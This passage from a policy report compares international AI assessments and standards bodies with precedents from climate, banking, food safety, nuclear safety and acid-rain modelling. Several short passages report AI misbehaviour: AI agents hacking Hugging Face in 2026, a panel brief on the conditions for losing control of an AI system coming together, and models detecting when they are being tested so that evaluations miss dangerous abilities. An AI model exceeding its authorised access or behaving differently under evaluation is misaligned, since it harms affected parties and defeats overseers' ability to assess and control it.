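It wrote that report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published it on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, from security and the economy to children's safety. Much of its value lies in what the panel was willing to call unknown:

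- whether AI's effect on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive
- what will happen to employment, especially for people starting their careers
- how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic
- whether the more than 40 existing types of AI governance instrument work

The panel is supposed to avoid prescribing policy, and it mostly does, though it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and developers. This is a mild recommendation, but it favours the UN, which hosts the panel.

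The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, so delegates had less than a week to read the report. Goldberg makes a similar point about the climate stocktake, where countries that receive a big report late can say they have no time to consider it. In September the Dialogue's co-chairs published an 18-page summary. They found some common ground, and the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the protection of children as a recurring theme. Governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

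The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the panel's first full annual report is to inform it. This time the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) predicts that these will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy in September 2027. The understandings would not bind anyone, but governments would at least have a text to negotiate, and the panel's findings could influence it.

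### The International AI Safety Report

A separate assessment began before the UN panel existed. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair a report on advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. The report lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. Civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also reviewed a draft. The writers decided which comments to accept. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat.

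| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Governments, through the UN | UN General Assembly | British government, after a summit |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Hear updates and give views | Nominate experts who comment on drafts |
| Subject | Climate change | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military uses | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
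| Frequency | Every six to seven years, recently | Yearly, with shorter briefs between | Roughly yearly |

This division of labour resembles the one the Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested, with a slow UN process and a quicker scientific one. Carnegie feared that a purely technical UN process would weaken the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every country. The UN panel has worked much faster than Carnegie expected, which makes the two assessments more alike. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, partly to complement the panel's work.

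The two assessments are not independent. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of his senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly. If both reach the same conclusion, a government should not treat that as two separate confirmations.

### Can an assessment keep up with AI?

The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks the best AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 in a year. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. At the estimated rate, a minister who relied on that figure ten months later would have underestimated the length of those tasks by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7. An assessment on the IPCC's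 schedule would be too slow to tell ministers what current AI systems can do.

Short briefs reduce the delay. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face between May and July 2026. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, about two months after it ended. On the same trend, the tasks AI could handle would have grown by 22 to 41 per cent in that time, and most governments could tolerate a delay of that length.

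*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief was careful despite being produced quickly. It separated what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. But the panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel had about eight weeks for the whole exercise, roughly what IPCC reviewers have for a single round of comments.

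Publishing faster does not help when the evidence is missing. Both AI assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof of a danger may be too late to prevent it. The panel can summarise research within weeks, but it has to wait for someone to do the research, and often for a company to disclose what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, so the tests that assessments rely on may miss dangerous abilities. Better access to models might solve this problem.

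Assessments can still keep pace with some questions, because evidence about whether an AI law works, or how badly a translation system performs in Tigrinya, stays useful longer than a score on a coding test. The panel's November 2026 brief on capacity building covers such problems, including weak performance and weaker safety protections in less widely used languages. A ministry could use some of its advice for years. For example, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the panel advises countries to check how systems perform locally, using evaluation sets developed with native speakers.

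### Does independence cost influence?

When governments designed the UN panel, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Developing countries wanted a formal link through which governments could guide its administration and have more say in choosing experts. Richer countries refused any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he knows the dispute well and had a side in it. He argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's credibility, but that a panel cut off from governments may produce findings they consider irrelevant.

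The IPCC's experience supports both halves of his argument. Governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved, and this may have helped the authors in Hare's account of the first stocktake. But governments can also delete findings and hold up the whole programme. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a 2026 workshop also thought that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and that AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to press for them.

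The ozone panels suggest that scientists can influence governments without letting them edit or approve an assessment. Governments had already agreed when they would next decide on the limits and which reports they would consider. Cheap substitutes also made those decisions easier, so this one success does not settle the question. The UN's AI panel has similar independence and a fixed reporting date each year, but it has no decision-making body to report to, because the Dialogue was set up for discussion.

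Some arrangements fall between full approval and none. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that experts write the annual report and that a separate advisory council review it and add footnotes. A government could then put an objection on record without removing the finding, and readers could judge whether the objection was sound. The review would take some time, but much less than negotiating every line.

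The AI panel is also less independent of politics than its title implies. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete over AI and may favour their own interests. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, though the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which gives the panel some protection.

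Public praise from governments is weak evidence that they have used either AI assessment. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 Safety Report calling it useful to policymakers, but neither announced a decision based on it. Even when lawmakers cite a report in a law, they may be doing so only for its authority. Stronger evidence would be a government saying that it dropped a plan, changed a threshold or moved money because of a finding. Such evidence may be easiest to find in spending on capacity building, because budgets are public and the General Assembly has encouraged UN agencies to take the panel's work into account in that area.

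Both assessments are young. The IPCC's first report preceded the Paris Agreement by 25 years, while the UN panel has had only a few months to influence anyone. Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but the General Assembly can decide to end the panel at the September 2027 review.

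## Are voluntary standards followed, and do they become law?

Scientists can warn governments in an assessment that AI agents are hard to control. A voluntary standard goes further by setting out what developers should do about it, such as which tests to run and what records to keep. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but they often do because customers, insurers, banks, courts or legislatures put them at a disadvantage if they don't.

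### How a standard gains force

The simplest pressure to follow a voluntary standard comes from buyers. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, written by two private bodies that bring together national standards organisations. Microsoft asks some suppliers whose AI systems have sensitive uses to be certified to it, and a supplier that refuses loses the contract.

Insurers and lenders can also press companies to follow voluntary standards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect and rate one another's plants, and their mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Banks that have signed the Equator Principles write environmental standards into their loan contracts for large dams, mines and pipelines. Insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers, but in 2025 several American insurers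 asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which would leave them little reason to check how customers prevent AI accidents.

Courts can use a standard as evidence of reasonable care. Following one helps a defendant, but a judge may still expect more. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat company had to pay for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. Courts can apply standards this way only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to the defendant, and tracing harm is often difficult with AI.

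The strongest route is incorporation by reference, in which a law, treaty or contract makes a standard binding by citing it. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. American mechanical engineers then wrote a boiler code. States and cities adopted it as law, and US nuclear regulators still cite it in their rules for reactors.

Legislators who cite a standard can cite either a fixed edition or whichever edition is newest. A fixed edition becomes outdated, which matters for AI because, as Fort notes, ISO and IEC typically revise their standards only every five years. Citing the newest edition avoids this but lets a private committee change the law. Fort also notes that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall, since the two bodies get part of their income from royalties. People may then have to pay to read rules they must obey. For this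 reason, the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest required the European Commission to release several toy safety standards.

### Bank capital: regulators who write their own standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors set up in 1974, writes minimum standards for banks. The best known concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) states that it has no supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. But its members are central banks and bank supervisors, which agree on the standards and then write them into binding rules for banks in their own jurisdictions.

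The committee's latest package completes Basel III, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. One part, the output floor, limits how much a bank can reduce its capital by using its own risk model. If a bank's loans count as $100 billion of risky assets under the regulators' method and $50 billion under the bank's model, the bank must count at least $72.5 billion once the floor is fully in force. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4 billion. AI developers also assess the risk of their own products, so an AI standard might need a similar limit.

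Basel Committee members were supposed to apply the Basel III package from January 2023. According to the Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025), the output floor and the new rules on credit and operational risk were in force in about 80 per cent of the 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. The rules on market risk, which cover losses from trading, were in force in nearly 40 per cent. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* uses a stricter test for the same date and finds that about a third of jurisdictions had fully implemented every revised standard. Turkey and India had none of them fully in effect.

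The United States is the most important latecomer. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements substantially, and opponents put up billboards against them across the country. The regulators withdrew that plan in March 2026 and proposed another, under which only nine very large banking organisations would have to use the new Basel method (Freshfields, *Basel III Endgame, Take Two*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the departures from the Basel agreement "modest", but Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, counted more than 20 material ones that weakened the agreement. The Federal Reserve expected the whole set of proposals to reduce capital in the banking system slightly (*Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Reuters reported on 1 December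 2026 that Bowman expected a final vote by the end of the year, almost four years after the agreed date (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

The American delay led Britain and the EU to delay too. *Splintering Of The International Capital Framework?* (Blundell, 2025), a lawyer's account of the reforms, reports that Britain put off the whole package until January 2027 to see what the United States would do. The EU had applied most of the rules in January 2025 but postponed those on market risk until 2027, citing the need for a level playing field. Each feared putting its own banks at a disadvantage, much as an AI company fears losing ground if it runs tests that its rivals skip.

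The committee cannot penalise a member for adopting its standards late. It can publish reviews of how closely each member's rules match the standards, but a bad grade does not always lead to much change. In 2014 it judged the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because EU law exempted banks' derivatives contracts with many companies from one of the charges, but the EU kept the exemption.

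Basel standards therefore depend on national supervisors, who can fine a bank or take away its licence. AI has few officials with comparable powers outside the EU's AI Office. Even if they agreed on a standard, the directors of most AI safety institutes would still have to persuade a minister or a legislature to apply it. To copy Basel, an AI body would first need more members that regulate AI.

### Food: how a trade treaty gave Codex force

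The UN's food and health agencies set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write food standards. For three decades governments could largely ignore its work. Then, in January 1995, the new World Trade Organization (WTO) brought in an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health that named Codex as the source of international food safety standards. The agreement worked like this:

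1. Governments should base their food safety rules on Codex standards where these exist.
2. A rule that conforms to Codex is presumed to comply with the agreement.
3. A government may have a stricter rule if it can justify it with a scientific assessment of the risk.
4. Another government can challenge the stricter rule at the WTO and, if it wins and nothing changes, may get permission to impose tariffs in return.

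The dispute over beef hormones tested every step. European governments had banned growth hormones in their own cattle and, from 1989, in imported beef. Most American cattle farmers used them. In July 1995 Codex voted by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards that treated five of the hormones as safe when used properly. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban.

In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the EU, though on narrower grounds than the first panel. They held that a rule could be "based on" a Codex standard without matching it, and that the EU could choose more protection than Codex offered. But the EU had to support its ban with a risk assessment, and its studies did not look closely enough at hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. The EU kept the ban, so in 1999 the WTO let the United States impose tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade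 a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million. Under a 2009 deal, the EU kept the ban but let in more hormone-free beef, and the United States phased out its tariffs.

The Codex standard gave exporting countries a strong legal argument, and the treaty let them penalize countries that ignored it, but a large economy that cared enough could accept the penalties. The standards' new legal force also made Codex more political. In 2012 it approved residue limits for ractopamine, another growth drug, by only 69 votes to 67.

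AI has a partial counterpart in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers most product rules other than those on food safety. It requires governments to base technical rules on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The food agreement names Codex as the source of its standards, but this one names no single body. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI is an obvious candidate to supply them. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) reports that 60 countries take part in the committee, each with one vote. However, the WTO is less able to enforce its rules than it was in the 1990s, because the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges and the appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

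Copying Codex for AI safety also poses a problem. The food agreement let exporters challenge Europe's rule at the WTO for being too strict, but it gives a country no comparable way to complain that another government protects its own citizens too little. If trade law cited a weak AI standard, a country that required more testing might have to defend its rule, while one that required none would be safe from challenge. Supporters of strict rules should therefore want a demanding standard before they ask for a treaty to cite it.

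### Nuclear safety: advice beside inspections

The IAEA's safety standards aim to prevent accidents and protect people from radiation. They bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists, but they are only advice for most nuclear plants. A state can invite the agency to review a reactor or a regulator, and the state can decline the recommendations. By contrast, the agency's safeguards inspections, which look for nuclear material diverted to weapons, are compulsory.

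National regulators do most of the enforcing. They draw on the IAEA's standards when they write their own rules, and an operator that breaks those rules can lose its licence. Other organisations have also made some standards binding. The rules for shipping radioactive material by sea and air incorporate the IAEA's transport standard, so a carrier that ignores it may be breaking the law, even though the IAEA cannot fine anyone.

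Accidents sped up the move from advice to treaties. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on when a state should tell its neighbours about a radioactive release. Despite the guidelines, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and spoke only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Negotiators then used the guidelines as their starting text and turned much of them into a binding convention on early notification, which governments adopted five months after the explosion.

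The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and entered into force in 1996. Its members must have a regulator and a licensing system, and must report on their safety measures to meetings where other members question them. The convention commits them to broad principles rather than to the IAEA's detailed standards, and it has no penalties.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and that owners of existing plants make improvements towards the same goal. The United States and others opposed the amendment, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. The EU had already put similar objectives into law for its members in 2014.

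Few governments have the power to hold back a frontier AI model the way a national regulator can keep a plant from operating until it is licensed. An AI body could still write safety guidance now, so that it is ready when a government first wants to use it, perhaps after an accident.

### AI standards in late 2026

ISO and IEC published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. To get a certificate, an organisation must have a policy on AI, assess the risks and effects of its systems, train staff, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that it does all this. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Microsoft all have certificates covering some of their products or operations. The standard has therefore reached some of the companies whose models matter most, but these examples don't show what share of all AI developers use it.

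The standard is also easier to meet than its title may suggest. The company decides which products and departments the certificate covers, and it can leave out listed controls if it explains why they do not apply. The auditor checks how the company manages risk, but the standard sets no limit on how good at hacking a released model can be. A carefully run company could therefore hold a certificate and still sell a dangerous model.

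The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and leaves much of the detail to standards. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that follows a published standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must prove compliance another way.

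The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then another in August 2025. In October 2025 they agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). The first, EN 18286, covers companies' quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had been listed in the Official Journal. The others were still in development.

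Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the limited resources of the standards bodies, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in European standards work, and it had to reach consensus. In a later post, Smith described heated debates among its hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

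None of this work covers frontier models directly. According to the Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models by October 2026. Developers of these models can instead follow a code of practice, which can help them comply but does not carry the presumption of conformity.

American states have begun to cite standards too. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework. The law names the latest version of the generative AI framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, but also accepts other recognised frameworks. The original version of Colorado's 2024 AI law named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for companies' risk programmes. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers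 to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice into their published safety frameworks, but it does not name a standard. If a new international body's standard became well known, it could therefore affect what these developers must explain without an amendment to the law.

### Do voluntary standards speed up binding rules or delay them?

People who favour starting with voluntary standards think lawmakers will build on them. Microsoft describes industry standards as the first layer of AI governance, with national regulation and international agreements resting on them. Critics fear that governments will use the standards, or the wait for them, as a reason to delay regulation. There are examples to support both views.

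| Case | What came first | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident warnings | Voluntary IAEA guidelines, 1985 | Adopted a binding convention in 1986, after Chernobyl |
| Food safety | Codex standards, from 1963 | Cited them in a trade treaty that took effect in 1995 |
| Generative AI in Texas | NIST's voluntary framework, 2024 | Made following it part of a legal defence in 2025 |
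| Nuclear plant design | A Swiss proposal for a binding amendment, 2013 | Settled for a non-binding declaration in 2015 |
| High-risk AI in the EU | A binding law that relied on voluntary standards, 2024 | Postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the standards were late |
| Car emissions in the EU | A voluntary promise by manufacturers, 1998 | Passed a binding limit in 2009, after manufacturers missed their target |

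In the first three cases a voluntary text came before a binding one but did not necessarily cause it. Chernobyl created the demand for a notification treaty. Trade negotiators wanted a way to tell real food safety rules from disguised protection for farmers, and would have looked for some benchmark even without Codex. The guidelines and standards made agreement quicker because the technical arguments had already taken place. The ozone treaty's expert assessments helped governments in a similar way.

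The Swiss case is better evidence that voluntary commitments can replace binding rules, because governments considered a binding amendment and adopted a declaration instead. But without the declaration, opponents might have blocked the amendment anyway, leaving governments with no agreement.

The EU's AI Act provides the most direct evidence of delay. In May 2026 legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The missing standards are one reason given in the new law, but slow preparation by national authorities and pressure to reduce the burden on companies also contributed. Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*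 and concludes that they only gave the EU more time.

The Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, both on schedule and neither dependent on finished standards. The high-risk rules, which did depend on them, were delayed. This suggests that the unfinished standards contributed to the delay, although the high-risk rules also affect many more companies, which would have lobbied against them anyway.

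The European record also weakens the common argument, which K4DD repeats, that non-binding arrangements are quicker to adopt. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published the finished law three years and three months later. The first standard for it took three years and five months from the Commission's request. A small group can write a standard quickly for its own use, but once a law gives a standard legal weight, companies and campaigners have much more reason to argue over every clause.

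The car case supports both sides. In 1998 European manufacturers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The promise helped hold off legislation for a decade, and the average in 2008 was still about 154 grams. But because the promise contained a number and a date, nobody could dispute that the industry had missed it. In 2009 the EU set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, with fines, and by that year the official average was about 120. Emissions on the road fell by less than in the official tests, so part of the official improvement came from manufacturers learning to do well on the test.

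An AI standard with a measurable target would make a similar failure visible. If a standard said developers should publish the results of five specific tests before release, a legislature could count how many had done so two years later. A standard that says only that developers should evaluate their models for dangerous abilities is hard to break, and the consensus principles that the AI safety institutes have published are closer to this kind.

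Legislators can also keep a late standard from delaying their law. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing, and a Commission spokesperson said in April 2025 that it might consider temporary alternatives (Euronews, 2025). The EU postponed the deadlines instead. A firmer law would name a fallback in advance, such as a short list of required tests, and apply it automatically if the standard isn't ready when the rules take effect. Companies that preferred the standard would then have a reason to help finish it on time.

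## Can rivals share one model of risk?

A standard can cap the expected harm from an AI system only if the people applying it agree on how to calculate that harm. Insurers and governments already calculate expected harm from earthquakes, storms and floods, using catastrophe models. In the early 1990s, European governments used the results of one computer model, built by scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain, to negotiate a treaty on acid rain. AI researchers have begun to build risk models with similar methods.

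### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model has four parts:

1. a list of possible events, such as earthquakes of different sizes on each known fault, with the average number of times a year that each one happens
2. the exposure, meaning the people, buildings or other assets in harm's way
3. the vulnerability of those assets, meaning the share of their value that an event of a given strength destroys
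4. the loss from each event, which the modeller works out from the event's strength, the exposure and the vulnerability

Suppose a town has 2,000 brick houses worth $200,000 each, or $400 million in all. An earthquake that destroys a quarter of their value costs $100 million. If the owners strengthen the walls so that the same earthquake destroys only a tenth, the loss falls to $40 million. The modeller repeats this calculation for every event on the list, which may contain many thousands.

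To get the average yearly loss, the modeller multiplies each event's frequency by its loss and adds up the results:

average yearly loss = Σ (frequency × loss)

The chance that a year brings at least one event costing x or more is:

chance = 1 − e^(−F)

Here F is the combined yearly frequency of all events that cost x or more, and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that events happen independently. An invented list of three events, with losses in millions of dollars, shows how it works.

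| Event | Yearly frequency | Loss | Frequency × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Severe | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |
| Extreme | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2 |

The average yearly loss is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Two of the events cost 100 or more, so F is 0.022, and the chance of at least one such loss is about 2.2 per cent in a year and about 48 per cent over 30 years. An insurer needs both results. It has to collect at least 5 a year in premiums to break even, but if it kept only 5 in reserve, it would have an 11 per cent chance each year of a loss it could not pay.

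The average yearly loss depends heavily on the frequency of the extreme event, which is the hardest to estimate because the event happens only about once in 500 years. If the true frequency were 0.01 a year instead of 0.002, the average loss would rise from 5 to 13, while the chance of losing 100 or more would rise only to 3 per cent.

### Shared software for earthquakes

The Global Earthquake Model (GEM) Foundation gives away the software and data for this kind of calculation. It began in 2004, when the German delegation to the OECD's Global Science Forum proposed a workshop because earthquake scientists lacked a suitable place to discuss their work. GEM Foundation's *building resilience together* records that Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, became the first private sponsor with €5 million. GEM was set up as a non-profit in Pavia, Italy, in 2009. Its backers include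 universities, companies and UN agencies, according to GEM Foundation's *Partner with GEM*.

GEM's main product is the OpenQuake Engine, which calculates how strongly the ground is likely to shake and what the shaking would cost. GEM Foundation releases it under the GNU Affero General Public License. Anyone may use and change the code, but people who distribute a changed version, or offer one as an online service, must share their source code. Most of the models and data come with Creative Commons licences, whose conditions vary. GEM also publishes a scheme for describing buildings, so that engineers in Chile and Nepal can classify a brick house the same way.

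Some governments have used OpenQuake for official work. Canada's natural resources ministry used it for the hazard model behind the 2020 National Building Code, and Geoscience Australia used it for a national hazard assessment in 2018. The World Bank's disaster-risk facility began working with GEM in 2010. GEM Foundation recounts that in 2012 an executive at Willis Re, a reinsurance broker, noted that people could already attend training in the software. GEM Foundation's *Thanks*, the engine's acknowledgements page, lists more public partners, but a logo there is much weaker evidence that a partner uses the software than a building code based on it.

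Insurers compete, but they all benefit from better earthquake science and from being able to check the commercial models they buy. They also support the Oasis Loss Modelling Framework, an open-source platform that runs catastrophe models from different suppliers. A supplier can use the platform while keeping the details of its model private. AI companies might accept a similar arrangement.

Users of OpenQuake do not have to agree on its results. Two governments can enter different assumptions about the same fault and get different loss estimates. The governments negotiating over acid rain had a harder task because they had to agree on one set of numbers.

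### One model for East and West

Acid rain forms when pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, much of it from coal-fired power stations, dissolve in cloud water. Wind carries the pollution across borders, so governments had opposing interests. Britain sent more of it abroad than it received, while Norway received more than it sent. In 1979 governments signed a convention that required no specific cuts but set up scientific cooperation, with monitoring centres in Oslo and Moscow. In 1985, without using a computer model, 21 countries each agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels.

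A uniform cut is simple and looks fair, but it doesn't account for where the pollution lands. Limestone soils neutralise acid much better than granite soils, so a tonne of sulphur may do great damage in one place and little in another. In 1983, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) began building the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation (RAINS) model to take account of these differences. IIASA is near Vienna and had funding from scientific organisations in the East and the West.

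RAINS started with each country's energy use and calculated the resulting emissions and the cost of reducing them. It then estimated how much of each country's pollution fell in each part of Europe:

pollution landing at a place = Σ (a country's emissions × the share that lands there)

Finally, the model compared this total with the place's critical load, the amount of acid an ecosystem can absorb each year without long-term damage.

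To see why these links matter, suppose a lake has to receive 100 tonnes less sulphur a year. One tenth of country A's emissions land in the lake, and A can cut a tonne for $200. Half of country B's emissions land there, and B can cut a tonne for $300. Country A would have to cut 1,000 tonnes for $200,000, while B would have to cut only 200 tonnes for $60,000, even though each tonne costs more. RAINS could search for the cheapest combination of cuts across all of Europe, or show the effects of a plan that a user entered.

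In 1992, negotiators asked IIASA to analyse several plans for a new sulphur treaty. A lecture by Selin (2013), in *Case Study*, reproduces the results from an article co-written by two of the model's developers. "Gap closure" means cutting pollution above the critical load by 60 per cent in each place. Costs are in billions of German marks a year.

| Plan | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Yearly cost | Share of ecosystems protected |
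|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |
| Uniform 60 per cent cut | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| 60 per cent gap closure | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| The treaty as signed in Oslo in 1994 | 53% | 29 | 90% |

Compared with existing plans, the uniform cut would have cost an extra 2.4 billion marks for each additional percentage point of ecosystems protected. Gap closure would have cost 0.7 billion per point, and the signed treaty cost 1.2 billion. Governments therefore got much of the benefit of the model's best plan, but they agreed to pay 3 billion marks a year more than that plan required, for less protection.

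Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, describe the treaty as the gap-closure plan "with minor alterations". Both led work on the model, and their description seems somewhat generous to it, since the table shows the share of ecosystems left unprotected rising from 7 to 10 per cent. They also credit RAINS with saving several billion euros a year compared with a uniform cut. The table implies a saving of 5 billion marks (about €2.6 billion), part of which came from cutting emissions less.

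The differences came from bargaining over what each country would accept. Poorer western European countries resisted because they worried about costs and suffered little damage from acid rain, according to *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities* (Forster, 2010), a student paper that draws on earlier research. Greece won permission to measure its cuts against its emissions in 2000, and Portugal never signed.

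### Why opposing governments accepted RAINS

The researchers came from many countries, so no government could dismiss the results as a rival's propaganda. Governments supplied their own emissions figures and reviewed the data with IIASA. The modellers worked within the convention's committees, and negotiators could compare RAINS with two other models. According to Hordijk and Amann, officials without technical training could learn to query the model in a few hours.

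The negotiators also had years to get used to the science. Selin notes that before the 1985 agreement, some governments stalled by citing scientific uncertainty. By 1994 they were arguing about modelling methods rather than whether the pollution crossed borders. AI negotiators could not avoid the need for such a period just by commissioning better software.

The Soviet Union had its own reasons to take part. In 1975 its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had called for cooperation with the West on the environment, energy or transport, and acid rain was a convenient subject. The model helped governments that already wanted an agreement find a cheaper one, but this is much weaker evidence that a model can make governments want to agree.

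Critical loads also made the negotiations seem less political than they were. Somebody had to decide what counted as damage and how many ecosystems to protect. In *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, Patt (1998) found that critical loads contained many of the uncertainties and political decisions that had discredited cost-benefit analysis, the method they replaced. Policymakers overlooked this because they wanted to act quickly. Setting an "acceptable" level of AI risk would also be a political decision, however exact the calculation.

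### Did emissions fall because of the treaty?

Hordijk and Amann report that Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 60 per cent in 20 years. But Wettestad (1996) points out in *Acid Lessons?* that emissions can also fall because of a recession, higher energy prices or a move to nuclear power. Forster adds that Britain switched to cheaper gas-fired power stations and that eastern European industry shrank after 1989.

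Economists who have tried to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes reach different conclusions:

- Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, calculated what each country would have done in its own interest without a treaty. They concluded that the agreed cuts were no great leap beyond that.
- Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, compared actual emissions in 30 countries from 1960 to 2002. They estimated that the 1994 treaty reduced participants' emissions by about 4 per cent a year relative to other countries.

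An effect of 4 per cent a year would leave emissions about 28 per cent lower after eight years. But Aakvik and Tjøtta also found an effect of about 3 per cent a year for the 1985 agreement, which governments had reached without a model. The case for RAINS therefore rests mainly on getting more protection for the money, and much less on persuading governments to cut emissions further.

Governments evidently found the model useful, because they kept using it. IIASA had delivered about 900 copies in more than 50 countries by the late 1990s, according to its publication *The RAINS Model*. Negotiators used RAINS again for a 1999 treaty covering four pollutants, and its successor, GAINS, when they revised the treaty in 2012.

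### What AI risk models consist of

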